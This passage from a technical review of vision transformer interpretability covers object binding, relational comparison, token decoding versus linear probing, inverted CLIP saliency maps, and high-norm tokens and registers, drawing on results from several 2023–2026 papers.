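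Li and colleagues also examined a picture with two identical red cars, a third red car of another make, and a red boat. In DINOv2-Large, the probe's scores grouped patches by surface appearance in the early layers and by individual object in the middle layers. In the late layers, they grouped all the red cars together. Patch positions also became harder to decode near the end of the network. Li and colleagues suggest that the network uses position to separate objects and then discards it in favour of class information, though the evidence for this sequence comes from a few constructed pictures.

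To test whether the network uses the information, the researchers took the part of each token that the probe's matrix picks out and shuffled these parts among the patches of an image. They did this at the layer where the probe worked best, then retrained simple segmentation heads on the altered tokens. On a scale from 0 to 100, the score for labelling classes fell from 44.1 to 39.2, and the score for separating individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2. DINO's training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. Shuffling any equally large part of the tokens might do similar damage, but the researchers didn't test this.

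In a reverse test, the researchers replaced each patch's part with the average over its object, which raised the score for individual objects to 37.0. They used the true outlines to define the objects, so this supplied some of the answer.

### Similarity and position as alternative explanations

Two patches from the same object are usually close together and often look alike, so the probe might detect closeness and similarity instead of binding. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that distance matters a great deal. For pairs from the same object, the probe's output fell with the distance $d$ between the patches roughly as

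$$P(d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

In DINOv3, on photographs from the COCO dataset, it fell from 0.69 for the closest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The fitted $\lambda$ was about 5.5 patches, so the part that depends on distance shrinks to 37% of its value every 5.5 patches. On ADE20K, the probe recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs in objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6% in objects of 64 patches or more.

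The probe was also 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes, even after Singal matched the pairs by distance. With plain cosine similarity, the gap was only 5 to 6 points. The trained probe therefore does more than detect similar vectors, but part of what it adds is sensitivity to class, which doesn't help it separate two identical cars.

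Li and colleagues' evidence for a compact object code has a similar weakness. They placed four copies of a car in one picture and subtracted the tokens of one copy from the corresponding tokens of the other three. The differences formed three clusters, one for each of the other copies. But the copies were in different places, so tokens that encoded only position could produce the same clusters.

Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, removed similarity as a cue by training probes on pictures of two identical blobs, 5 to 12 pixels apart. Accuracy at the best layer was between 90.4% and 99.0% in seven models, with chance at about 50%. They then broke up the outlines by rotating each blob's patches individually or shuffling them within the blob. Accuracy fell by 6 to 12 points, to between 81% and 87%. Continuous outlines thus seem to help, while cues that survive the scrambling,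 such as closeness, account for most of the performance. Some of the drop could also come from training the probes only on whole blobs.

Tartaglini and Lepori traced the effect of outlines to attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, that give a neighbouring patch more weight when the outline continues into it than when that patch is rotated. Replacing the outputs of five such heads with their averages usually harmed the probe's performance more on whole blobs than on scrambled ones, at least in one layer per model. The effect was typically more selective than removing random heads, but the researchers call these results preliminary.

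Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026) used the strictest control in *Objects as Addresses*. They compared patch pairs from one object with pairs from two objects of the same class in the same photograph. For instance, for every pair of patches three rows and one column apart within one zebra, they included a pair with the same offset across two zebras. Class and relative position therefore cannot indicate whether two patches belong to the same object.

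Sabri and colleagues scored each measure by how often it ranks a same-object pair above a different-object pair, where 0.5 is chance. Before matching, closeness alone scored 0.79. After matching, the cosine similarity of whole tokens scored only 0.55 to 0.63 across eight models, while each model's best measure based on queries, keys or attention weights scored 0.62 to 0.81. In DINOv2, for example, attention weights in the best head scored 0.80 and whole tokens 0.56. Some heads therefore distinguish individual objects of the same class even when the cosine similarity of whole tokens barely does. Sabri and colleagues trained no probe, so it is unclear how much of Li and colleagues' 90% would remain after the same matching.

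In the best heads, patches of one object tend to attend to the same region of the image, while patches of another object attend to a different region. When Sabri and colleagues described each patch only by the average position it attends to, this still separated individual objects with a score of 0.87 in DINOv2. Artificial attention that depended only on distance scored 0.52, so the tendency of nearby patches to attend to nearby places doesn't explain the result.

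Two pixel-identical copies of a zebra also produced separate regions in layer 10 of 12. When the researchers moved one copy, its region moved by 4.7 patches on average, while the other copy's region moved by 1.0. However, Li and colleagues' probe had treated identical cars as the same object in the late layers of a larger DINOv2. The two findings are compatible if individual heads preserve a distinction that a probe trained on whole tokens misses.

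Sabri and colleagues then edited the part of a query that selects a region of the image. For a patch on person A, they replaced this part with the corresponding part from a patch on person B, then measured one attention head's attention to B minus its attention to A. Over 215 photographs, this difference rose from −0.50 to +0.22, while random edits of the same size left it at −0.49, so the query controls where that head attends. Heads in the two later layers still attended more to person A, so the edit did not reassign the patch to person B throughout the network.

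These studies also change the conclusion about MAE, which can evidently keep objects apart. It had the highest accuracy of any model on Tartaglini and Lepori's blobs, and its attention weights separated individuals as well as those of any model in Sabri and colleagues' test. But Singal's probe, trained on MAE's tokens for COCO photographs of natural scenes, recovered little of this separation and performed close to chance.

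Singal proposes, but has not run, an experiment that disturbs the position information directly to see whether binding breaks down. Sabri and colleagues edited only one head's query. None of these studies shows that an image classifier's prediction depends on binding.

### Attaching features to the right object

Binding also has to connect features with each other. A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as one of a red circle and a blue square. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much information DINOv2-Large retains about which colour goes with which shape. Each picture held 18 objects from a set of 64, made from eight colours and eight shapes. Specifying which objects were present took 39.9 bits.

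The best probe of the class token recovered 19.4 bits (48.5%), while another probe recovered 36.8 bits (92.2%) from all the patch tokens together. An imperfect probe underestimates how much information is present, so the class token may contain more than half. The gap is still large, and it matters for any classifier that uses only the class token.

### Comparing two objects

To decide whether two objects are the same, a network needs each object's features and a way to compare them. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) trained vision transformers on two same-or-different tasks. In the easier task, each picture shows two objects, which count as "same" only if they match in both shape and colour. In the harder task, each picture shows two pairs of objects, and the answer is "same" if both pairs match or neither does, so the network has to compare the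 results of two comparisons.

Combining 16 shapes with 16 colours gave 256 possible objects. Each object filled exactly one large patch or four small ones on a white background, which made grouping patches much easier than in a photograph. The table gives accuracy on new pictures, with chance at 50%. The last column gives accuracy on the easier task with realistic 3D scenes, which the networks had not seen in training.

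| Earlier training | Images used for it | Two objects | Two pairs | Realistic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | 99.3% | 98.3% | 93.9% |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | 99.5% | 98.2% | 48.0% |
| Supervised | 14.2 million | 97.5% | 89.3% | 53.0% |
| DINO | 1.28 million | 95.6% | 87.7% | 50.9% |
| MAE | 1.28 million | 98.0% | 93.4% | 52.4% |
| None | 0 | 80.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |

In CLIP, the patches of an object attended mainly to each other in the first six of 12 layers. Attention between the two objects then peaked in the seventh layer. Lepori and colleagues call these the perceptual stage and the relational stage. In the task with two pairs, attention within each pair peaked before attention between pairs.

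To test what each stage does, the researchers intervened on the tokens. For the perceptual stage, they searched for a set of directions that contains an object's colour but not its shape, then copied the values along those directions from an object in another picture. If the network compares a red square with a blue square, for instance, copying red into the blue square should change the answer to "same". The other picture was also a "different" example, so copying a finished answer would not have caused this change. The swaps worked in the early layers, for colour and shape separately, and copying from the wrong object failed. From the sixth layer on, the swaps did no better than chance, which suggests that the network had already used the object features by then.

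Next, they inserted artificial colour or shape vectors into the representations of both objects to test whether the comparison works for any pair of vectors. It worked best for sums of two real colour or shape vectors and less well for averages. It rarely worked for vectors sampled from the range of real ones, and never for random vectors. The comparison therefore isn't limited to memorised objects, but it still depends on familiar features.

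In the task with two pairs, a linear probe found one direction for "same" and one for "different". Adding the opposite direction to a pair's tokens in the sixth layer reliably reversed CLIP's judgment of that pair. Doing so in later layers did not, although the probe could still decode the judgment there. DINOv2 gave similar results, but the intervention was much less effective in the supervised, DINO and MAE models.

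The two stages are neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. MAE and DINO had no clear division into stages but scored above 95% on the easier task. DINOv2 showed the stages on the realistic scenes but performed at chance. Lepori and colleagues suspect that training on more images produces the stages, but the models also differ in training objective.

Networks without pretraining could fail at either stage. One trained on only 32 combinations of shape and colour scored 76.5% on the easier task. Adding a training objective that separated shape from colour raised accuracy to 94.6%, and adding one that enforced the order of attention raised it to 93.9%. On the task with two pairs, neither objective alone brought accuracy above 55%, but using both raised it to 94.1%, and to 77.4% on unseen combinations.

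*Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) reports a related division in recent vision-language models, where an early circuit is organised by object features and a late one by relations. Removing the relational heads lowered performance on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, more than removing random heads did. These systems include a language model, so the same division may not exist in their image encoders.

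### From objects to abstract concepts

Some labels, such as "angry", don't name an object, but an icon can express them through cues such as a red face and fire. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, studied how CLIP and DINOv2 link such cues to the abstract word. They collected about 270,000 icons for 1,355 abstract concepts and analysed 100 concepts in each of three groups of icons: those without the written label, those consisting mainly of it, and those combining it with other images. CLIP ranked the right concept first for 74.3% of the icons they analysed.

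They approximated every MLP block with a transcoder, a wide network that produces nearly the same output from a limited number of active features. The influence of one feature on another is its activation multiplied by the effect of a small change:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}$$

The analysis started from the concept's logit and divided the credit for it among the features that raised it, then repeated this backwards through the layers. If a fire feature contributes 3 and a red feature contributes 1, they receive 75% and 25% of the credit. The features' names came from comparing their activations with a language model's descriptions of the icons.

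Colours and simple shapes received most of the credit in the early layers. The share going to objects, written words and abstract features grew gradually with depth. For icons containing written text, the models also used a separate route from visual strokes to text features, though this route was much weaker in DINOv2. To check whether the links were meaningful, three people judged 300 of the strongest. Where a majority agreed, 74.6% of the links had a specific relation to the concept, compared with 22.9% of mismatched pairs.

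Ding and colleagues then added noise to the features on the most important paths. Strong noise on features that carried half of the credit reduced the probability of the right concept about sevenfold, while noise on random features had almost no effect. In the reverse test, keeping the circuit and only 3% to 4% of the other features nearly restored the logit, but keeping a random circuit of the same size did not.

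These tests are good evidence that the circuits matter for the prediction, but weaker evidence that objects such as fire are the decisive link, because the noise affected colours, shapes and objects together. The method also averages activations over all patches, so it doesn't record whether the fire and the face belong to the same figure. Removing only the fire feature and leaving the red colour in place would test the proposed link more directly.

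## What can be read from a single patch token

Researchers also examine individual patch tokens to find out what information each one contains, such as the class of the image or the distance to a surface. They do this by training a linear probe or by token decoding.

A linear probe learns its own weights, so given enough labelled examples, it can find information in any direction of the token's 768-dimensional space, provided a weighted sum of the token's numbers can extract it. Token decoding reuses the model's output head, which assumes that patch tokens represent classes in the same directions as the final class token. This assumption is more natural in language models, where researchers call the method the logit lens, because training applies the output head to every token. In a vision transformer with a class token, training applies the head only to that token.

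Suppose tokens have two dimensions and the output head scores "goldfinch" using only the first coordinate. Three networks could then represent the same bird as follows.

| Network | Token on the bird | Token on the background | Decoded score, bird | Decoded score, background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| B | (−2, 0) | (0, 0) | −2 | 0 |
| C | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

A trained probe can separate bird from background perfectly in networks A, B and C. A decoded map highlights the bird in A and the background in B, and is blank in C.

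### Final patch tokens with and without a class token

Raghu and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens from two ViT-B/32 networks, one with a class token and one with average pooling. They trained a separate probe for each layer and position to predict the ImageNet class, using ten images per class, then averaged the accuracy over all positions. In the highest layers of the pooled network, probes on single tokens were about as accurate as probes on the average of all tokens. In the network with a class token, probes on single patch tokens did very poorly, although probes on the class token did as well as those on the pooled network's average.

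Raghu and colleagues suggest that patch tokens in the class-token network still mainly represent their own location. They found that most final tokens in such networks were most similar to the image patch at their own position. This pattern was much weaker with average pooling.

Ghiasi and colleagues concluded the opposite, that all tokens hold roughly the same information after the last layer. Using token decoding, they took the output head of a ViT-B/16 with a class token and applied it to single patch tokens from the last layer. ImageNet accuracy averaged 75.75% across positions and reached 80.16% at the best position, compared with 84.20% for the class token.

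The output head is a linear classifier, so a probe with enough training data could have found weights at least as good as the head's. The low accuracy of probes trained on ten images per class therefore doesn't show that the information is missing. The networks also differed, because Raghu and colleagues had trained theirs on the labels of JFT-300M, whereas Ghiasi and colleagues' network already had an output head for the ImageNet classes.

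### Projecting patch tokens into class space

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, applied token decoding to every layer of seven vision transformers. For each token, they sorted the classes by their decoded logits and calculated how high the correct class ranked:

$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{rank of the correct class}}{\text{number of classes}}$$

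The rank starts at 0, so this "class identifiability" is 1 when the correct class has the highest logit. With 1,000 classes, it is 0.75 when the correct class comes 251st, and random logits would give about 0.5.

The share of final patch tokens scoring exactly 1 was 60.7% in ViT-B/32, 67.0% in ViT-B/16 and 72.6% in ViT-L/16, compared with 0.1% by chance. It was lowest, at 52.1%, in a ViT-B/16 with average pooling. Raghu and colleagues found the opposite order with probes. A likely reason is that average pooling only requires the average of the tokens to favour the right class, so individual tokens can favour other classes, as they did in Murphy's networks. A trained probe could still find class information in those tokens.

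In ViT-B/16, 97.5% of images had at least one final patch token that decoded to the correct class, although the model classified only 85.7% correctly. Vilas and colleagues conclude that even misclassified images retain information about the right class. But with 196 patch tokens, each image has 196 chances of a correct answer, and one would have to know the correct class already to pick the right token.

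Average identifiability rose over the layers in all the models. It rose earlier for patches that showed the object, but in deep layers background patches also scored high. To find out where this information came from, Vilas and colleagues disabled parts of the attention in ViT-B/32. Setting all attention between different patches to zero lowered the share of correctly decoded tokens from 60.7% to 0.12%, close to chance. Blocking the patches' attention to the class token changed nothing.

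This shows that the trained network depends on the exchange between patches. It does not show that an isolated patch can never reveal the class. Murphy's network without attention learned to classify from isolated patches, though with only 100 classes.

In another test, the researchers removed either the object patches or the background patches from the input. Without the background, the share of object tokens that decoded to the right class fell from 71.9% to 44.7%. Removing the object reduced the share for background tokens from 56.2% to 38.7%, so more than a third of them still decoded correctly even though the input contained none of the object's pixels. A patch can therefore be bright on a decoded map without containing any information from the object.

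### How attention and MLP blocks build the class

Vilas and colleagues also compared the correct class's logit in each block's input and output. In at least some layers, attention blocks increased this logit for more tokens than expected by chance, especially for the class token. MLP blocks did so mainly around the second-to-last layer and were below chance elsewhere, except in the network with average pooling.

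The MLP block multiplies each of its hidden numbers by its own fixed vector and adds up the results. These vectors can also be decoded into class logits. One vector in a late layer of ViT-B/32 has its highest logits for rackets, tennis balls, ping-pong balls, volleyballs and croquet balls. In the second-to-last layers, the vectors of the most active hidden numbers favoured the correct class more often when the model classified the image correctly than when it did not.

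The timing fits the architecture, because in a network with a class token, the MLP block in the second-to-last layer is the last one whose changes to patch tokens can affect the prediction. In the pooled network, the last MLP block's changes to patch tokens can still affect the prediction, and that block had the most influence on what tokens decoded to.

To test which patches matter, Vilas and colleagues estimated how much the class token's decoded prediction would improve if the token gave each patch more attention. They added up these estimates over layers and heads, then removed patches in order of importance. ViT-B/32's accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly after they removed up to 60% of the least important patches.

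Vilas and colleagues repeated the removal test using linear probes trained on each token. In some inner layers, the probes identified the class more accurately than token decoding did, but the probes' scores didn't significantly predict which patches mattered to the model. The researchers count this as an advantage of their method. But the comparison is uneven, because their importance score measures a patch's potential influence on the class token, while the probe's score measures only what the patch token contains. The result is stronger evidence that a token's class information is a poor guide to its importance than it is evidence that decoding is better than probing.

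### Decoded maps that highlight the background

Schaffer and colleagues tested whether decoded maps highlight the right part of the image. They calculated the correct class's logit $S$ for every patch token, then averaged it separately over the object's patches and the background's patches. They call an image's map aligned if the object has the higher average, inverted if the background does, and unexplainable if the two are about equal. A model's score is the percentage of images in which the object outscores the background:

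$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{\text{number of images with } S_{\text{obj}} > S_{\text{bg}}}{\text{number of images}}$$

They call a model aligned if $\mathcal{A}$ is at least 66.7%, inverted if it is below 33.3%, and unexplainable in between. For models that predict from the class token alone, they used the second-to-last layer, because the loss doesn't affect the final patch tokens. The images came from PartImageNet++, which includes outlines of the objects.

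| Model | Object outscores background | Classification accuracy | Type of map |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4% | 91.2% | Aligned |
| ViT-S/16, trained on ImageNet only | 98.4% | 89.7% | Aligned |
| DeiT-B | 92.2% | 95.6% | Aligned |
| DINOv2-L | 63.5% | 92.6% | Unexplainable |
| DINOv2-L with registers | 41.1% | 93.2% | Unexplainable |
| ViT-B/16, trained with SAM | 6.4% | 92.4% | Inverted |
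| DeiT-S | 1.4% | 90.6% | Inverted |

DeiT-S and the ViT-S/16 in the table have the same architecture and were both trained only on ImageNet, but with different recipes. Their accuracy is almost equal, yet their maps are opposites. SAM (sharpness-aware minimization) is an optimiser designed to find weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss.

Longer vectors in the object's patches could make negative logits more negative and so invert the map. Schaffer and colleagues ruled this out by using the cosine between each token and the class direction, which ignores length. DeiT-S scored 1.3% with the cosine. Register tokens don't explain the differences either, since the Small and Base versions of DINOv2 had aligned maps with and without them.

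The score $\mathcal{A}$ counts images without measuring how large the difference is, so a value near 50% can hide distinct groups. In the second-to-last layer of DINOv2-L without registers, maps were inverted for animals and unexplainable for other classes. In the last layer, they were unexplainable for animals and aligned for other classes.

An inverted map can also occur with high identifiability, because Vilas and colleagues compare classes within a token, while Schaffer and colleagues compare tokens within an image. Suppose an object patch has logits of 4 for "goldfinch" and 1 for "canary", while a background patch has 5 and 6. Only the object patch decodes to "goldfinch", but the background patch has the higher goldfinch logit.

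For CLIP, $S$ is the cosine similarity between a patch token and a sentence such as "a photo of a goldfinch". With CLIP-B/16, the object scored higher than the background in only 2.0% of images. All the CLIP-style models that Schaffer and colleagues tested had inverted maps, including 29 that varied in size, training data and length of training. A model they trained with SigLIP's loss, which is computed separately for each image-text pair, also had inverted maps, though the object scored higher in 22.5% of images.

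*A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023) had already described this reversal in CLIP and treated it as a problem. An inverted map can still help locate an object. In the examples in *CLIP Tricks You* (2026), the patches least similar to the description are clustered on the object it describes. *AnchorPrune* (2026) uses CLIP similarity to help choose which patches to pass on to a language model. With 32 patches kept, reversing the similarity raised the score from 74.2 to 85.3 on POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that aren't there.

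### Training runs with opposite maps

To find out what determines the type of map, Schaffer and colleagues trained small 12-layer vision transformers on artificial 20 × 20 pixel images. Each image contained an 8 × 8 object placed at random on a background of noise. The noise was independent of the class, so only the object could be used to identify the class. They trained 198 classifiers and analysed 232 CLIP-style networks that matched images with vectors instead of captions.

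The ratio of the spread of the object's pixel values to the spread of the background's had the largest effect. Classifiers tended to produce aligned maps when the background varied more than the object, and inverted maps when it varied less. When the two spreads were similar, the classifiers' maps were mostly unexplainable. CLIP-style networks tended to produce inverted maps at both extremes and aligned maps when the spreads were similar.

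These were only tendencies. In one CLIP-style setup, three training runs that differed only in their random seed produced one aligned network, one inverted network and one unexplainable network. Networks trained on the same task performed about equally well, so failed training doesn't explain the differences in the maps.

The experiments show that neither the type of training nor the data fully determines the map. They don't explain why every CLIP-style model trained on real photographs had an inverted map. In photographs, unlike in these images, the background often provides information about the class.

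### A toy transformer with three kinds of map

Schaffer and colleagues also proved that a classifier can be optimal with any of the three kinds of map. In their toy problem, an image is a row of $N$ numbers $z_1, \dots, z_N$. One random position holds the object. If the object's class is $i$, its value comes from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The other positions hold background, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.

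For each position $n$ and class $i$, the evidence that the position holds an object of that class is

$$e_{i,n} = \frac{\exp\big(-(z_n-\mu_i)^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\big)}{\exp\big(-z_n^2 / 2\sigma^2\big)}$$

This is proportional to how much likelier the value $z_n$ is for such an object than for background. Because the object could be anywhere, the optimal classifier adds up the evidence over all positions:

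$$\text{logit}_i = \log v_i + \beta_i, \qquad v_i = \sum_{n=1}^N e_{i,n}$$

The constant $\beta_i$ depends on how common the class is and on its spread, but not on the image.

The toy transformer computes these logits with one attention head. Each patch token starts with a constant and its evidence for every class. The class token has the same constant but zeros in place of the evidence. The head gives all $N+1$ tokens equal attention, and its value matrix multiplies them by $(N+1)\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a number one can choose. Every token therefore receives $\alpha$ times the sum of all tokens, which the residual stream adds to what the token already held:

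$$\text{class token: } \alpha v_i \qquad\qquad \text{patch token: } e_{i,n} + \alpha v_i$$

The output head divides by $\alpha$, takes the logarithm and adds $\beta_i$. For the class token, $\alpha$ cancels out and the result is the optimal logit. For a patch token, the result is

$$S_{i,n} = \log\left(v_i + \frac{e_{i,n}}{\alpha}\right) + \beta_i$$

If $\alpha$ is negative, attention reverses the sign of the evidence it collects and the output head reverses it back. The patch's own evidence reaches the output head through the residual stream, so only the output head reverses its sign. As a result, patches that contain more evidence get lower decoded scores.

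For example, suppose the object's patch has evidence of 4 for the correct class, two background patches have evidence of 1 each, and $\beta_i$ is 0. Then $v_i = 6$.

| $\alpha$ | Class token's logit | Object patch | Each background patch | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | log 6 = 1.79 | log 10 = 2.30 | log 7 = 1.95 | Aligned |
| −1 | log 6 = 1.79 | log 2 = 0.69 | log 5 = 1.61 | Inverted |
| 100 | log 6 = 1.79 | log 6.04 = 1.80 | log 6.01 = 1.79 | Almost flat |

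The theorem covers every positive $\alpha$ and every $\alpha$ of −1 or below. When $\alpha$ is between −1 and 0, the logarithm can be undefined for some patches.

A background patch can by chance look more like the object than the object itself does, so the theorem is about averages. To prove it, let $x$ be the object's value and $y$ the value of a background patch, and let $D(x,y)$ be the difference between their decoded scores. Let $L$ be the ratio of a value's probability density under the object's distribution to its density under the background's. The evidence is proportional to $L$, so $D(x,y)$ has the same sign as $\alpha\,(L(x)-L(y))$. Swapping $x$ and $y$ reverses the sign of $D$, which makes it possible to rewrite the average difference as

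$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y\,\sim\,\text{background}}\big[(L(x)-L(y))\,D(x,y)\big]$$

The product inside the brackets has the same sign as $\alpha\,(L(x)-L(y))^2$, so the average is positive for positive $\alpha$ and negative for $\alpha \le -1$, unless the class has the same distribution as the background.

The class token's logits are identical for every allowed $\alpha$, so the training loss doesn't favor an aligned map. Unlike real classifiers, the toy model has a logarithm in its output head. Schaffer and colleagues show that a linear head would still choose the same classes and allow all three kinds of map, though its probabilities would no longer be exact. The proof shows that each kind of map is possible but doesn't predict which kind a real network will have.

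### Information that is present but not used

Patch tokens can contain class information that the output head can't decode, so a failed decoding doesn't show that the information is absent. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that in language models, too, the top-ranked words may leave out information that later layers depend on. A failed probe is also inconclusive. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the probe may not be expressive enough. Even a successful probe may detect information left over from earlier processing that the model no longer uses.

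Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, trained probes on single patch tokens of a ViT-B/16 to detect object boundaries and estimate distance. Boundary detection was best in layer 5, with an average precision of 0.83 (1 would be perfect), and fell to 0.62 in the last layer. A network with random weights scored 0.60. The average error in distance was 0.88 metres at best, compared with about 1.1 metres in the random network. Sanghavi concludes that boundaries emerge two to three layers before depth, but the linear probe's distance error differed by no more than a millimetre between layers 5 and 8.

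Sanghavi also removed from each token the direction that the depth probe uses, which increased the probe's error by 49% to 165%. The error was bound to rise, because without that direction the probe gives the same answer for every patch. The test therefore doesn't show whether the network uses depth to classify images.

Vision-language models can answer wrongly even when their image tokens contain the information needed for the right answer. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, tested LLaVA and Qwen on questions about the colour, material or shape of objects. They decoded the image tokens at each layer of the language model and trained a small classifier on how the right word ranked against its alternatives. They estimate that the needed information was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

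To allow for mistakes by the probe, they also tested it on images with the relevant object made harder to see. For instance, if the probe finds no evidence of the object in 20% of the errors, and this rises to 80% when the object is blurred, then at least 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 75% of the errors count as cases of unused information. This holds only if the probe finds no evidence at least as often when the information is truly missing as when the object is blurred. The actual lower limits were 77.5% and 61.0%. Increasing attention to the object corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it hadn't.

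In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a ViT-B/32 to count black shapes, then compared linear probes for the count with activation patching. In one test, they copied an object's token from an image with two objects into an image that contained only that object. In the middle layers, this changed the prediction from 1 to 2, even though probes could recover little about the count from such tokens. In the final layers, probes on object tokens were more than 90% accurate, but copying the tokens no longer changed the prediction.

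A probe could also read the count from the class token before the token controlled the prediction. The probe was about 90% accurate by the middle layers, but copying the class token from one image to another changed the answer only when done in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention was still adding information from the patches in the layers between, which would overwrite the copied count.

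There is strong evidence that the final object tokens go unused, since nothing uses the patch tokens after the last layer. The evidence is weaker that the middle-layer tokens hold little information about the count, because the probes were trained on only 750 images and a larger set might have revealed more. However, in images with three or four objects, copying tokens often changed the count without restoring the full number, which fits the idea that these tokens contain only partial information about the total.

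## High-norm patch tokens and registers

In many vision transformers, a few patch tokens have a much larger norm (vector length) than the others. Papers call these high-norm tokens, outliers or artifacts. They usually come from plain background areas, yet a probe can often identify the class of the whole image from one of them.

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found high-norm patch tokens while investigating why LOST worked poorly with DINOv2. LOST, which finds objects without labels by comparing patch features, had worked well with DINO, and DINOv2 was strong at segmentation and depth estimation. DINOv2's attention maps had bright spots in the background, and the tokens at those spots had about ten times the usual norm.

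"Vision Transformers Need Registers" reports the norms of the final patch tokens in DINOv2's giant model, which has 40 layers. Most were between 0 and 100, but a small separate group had much higher norms. About 2.37% of the tokens exceeded the paper's cutoff of 150, or roughly six of the 256 patches in a 224 × 224 pixel photograph. DINO's ViT-B/16 had no such group.

To find out where these tokens occur, Darcet and colleagues compared every patch with its four neighbours before the first layer. The patches whose tokens later developed high norms were unusually similar to their neighbours, as patches in uniform areas are. They were also more common near the border of the image, probably because photographers tend to put their subject in the centre.

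Among six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest (Large, Huge and giant) had high-norm tokens in their output. In the giant model, the norms of these tokens separated from those of the other patch tokens around layer 15, and only after about a third of training.

### Three probes

Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens from the giant model to predict the token's position in the grid, the pixels of its patch and the class of the image. The table includes two of the 14 datasets they used for the class probe.

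| Probe | Ordinary patch tokens | High-norm tokens | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position | 41.7% | 22.8% | |
| Pixel reconstruction error | 18.38 | 25.23 | |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |

High-norm tokens contain less information about their own patch. Reconstructing a patch's pixels from its token gives a higher error for high-norm tokens than for other tokens, even though high-norm tokens tend to occur in uniform patches, which should be easier to reconstruct than detailed ones.

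High-norm patch tokens contain more information about the whole image than ordinary patch tokens do, though the difference varies widely between datasets. Classifying images from a single high-norm token instead of an ordinary one improves accuracy by only three percentage points on ImageNet, but by 62 points on aircraft. A plain patch of background does not show the type of aircraft, so the token must have received that information from other patches.

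Darcet and colleagues suggest that large, sufficiently trained networks recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store, process and retrieve global information. The probes support the claim about storage, but they can't show that the network later retrieves what it stored.

### What adding registers changed

If the network needs places to store information, extra tokens could provide them without taking over any patches. Darcet and colleagues added register tokens to the input. Like the class token, each register starts as a learned vector that is the same for every image, but the register's final value is not used. The team trained DeiT-III (a supervised model), OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and DINOv2, each with and without four registers.

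The high-norm patch tokens disappeared from all three. A single register was enough to remove the visible artifacts from DINOv2, and four registers added less than 2% to the computation.

The registers seem to have taken over the role of the high-norm patch tokens. In DINOv2 trained with registers, only registers had high norms. In a model with one register, a probe on that register identified aircraft with 71.1% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for a probe on the high-norm patches of a model without registers. The ordinary patch tokens hardly changed, and probes identified their positions about equally well with registers (65.8%) and without them (66.3%).

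| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score | Images in which LOST found an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7% | 38.9 | 11.7% |
| DeiT-III with registers | 84.7% | 39.1 | 27.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2% | 26.6 | 38.8% |
| OpenCLIP with registers | 78.1% | 26.7 | 37.1% |
| DINOv2 | 84.3% | 46.6 | 35.3% |
| DINOv2 with registers | 84.8% | 47.9 | 55.4% |

Registers made little difference to classification. They made a large difference to object discovery, except in OpenCLIP, where Darcet and colleagues ran the discovery method, LOST, on the value vectors. Even without registers, OpenCLIP's artifacts were visible in its queries and keys but not in its values, apparently because the value matrix discards whatever gives these tokens their high norm.

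### Which models have high-norm tokens

Later studies found high-norm tokens in smaller models too. Bach, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *Registers in Small Vision Transformers*, found them in DeiT-III Small, where registers removed them only partly and improved performance modestly. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, confirmed that the largest versions of DINOv2, DeiT-III and OpenCLIP have them, and also found them in DeiT-III Small and OpenCLIP Base. OpenCLIP Base had at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP Huge, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model has them.

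Whether tokens that attract a lot of attention also have high norms depends on the layer too. Baxevanakis and colleagues measured norms after the last layer and found that DINOv2-Large had strong artifacts in its attention maps but a much cleaner map of norms. They concluded that tokens can attract a lot of attention without having a high norm. But Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) found in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* that norms in this model fall sharply in the last layer. One layer earlier, background tokens that attracted unusually strong attention had an average norm of 523, compared with about 55 for the other patches.

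The same may be true of DINOv2-Base. Neither Darcet and colleagues nor Baxevanakis and colleagues found high-norm tokens in its output, but Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, found some in its second-to-last layer.

| Model | Sizes with high-norm tokens | Sizes without |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | | Small, Base |
| DINOv2 | Base (second-to-last layer only), Large, Huge, giant | Small (last layer) |
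| DeiT-III | Small to Huge | |
| CLIP and OpenCLIP | Base to giant | |
| SigLIP 2 | Base to giant | |
| MAE | | Large |

The entry for MAE comes from *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), which also examined vision transformers. In MAE's Large model, one dimension had a large activation in every token, so no token stood out.

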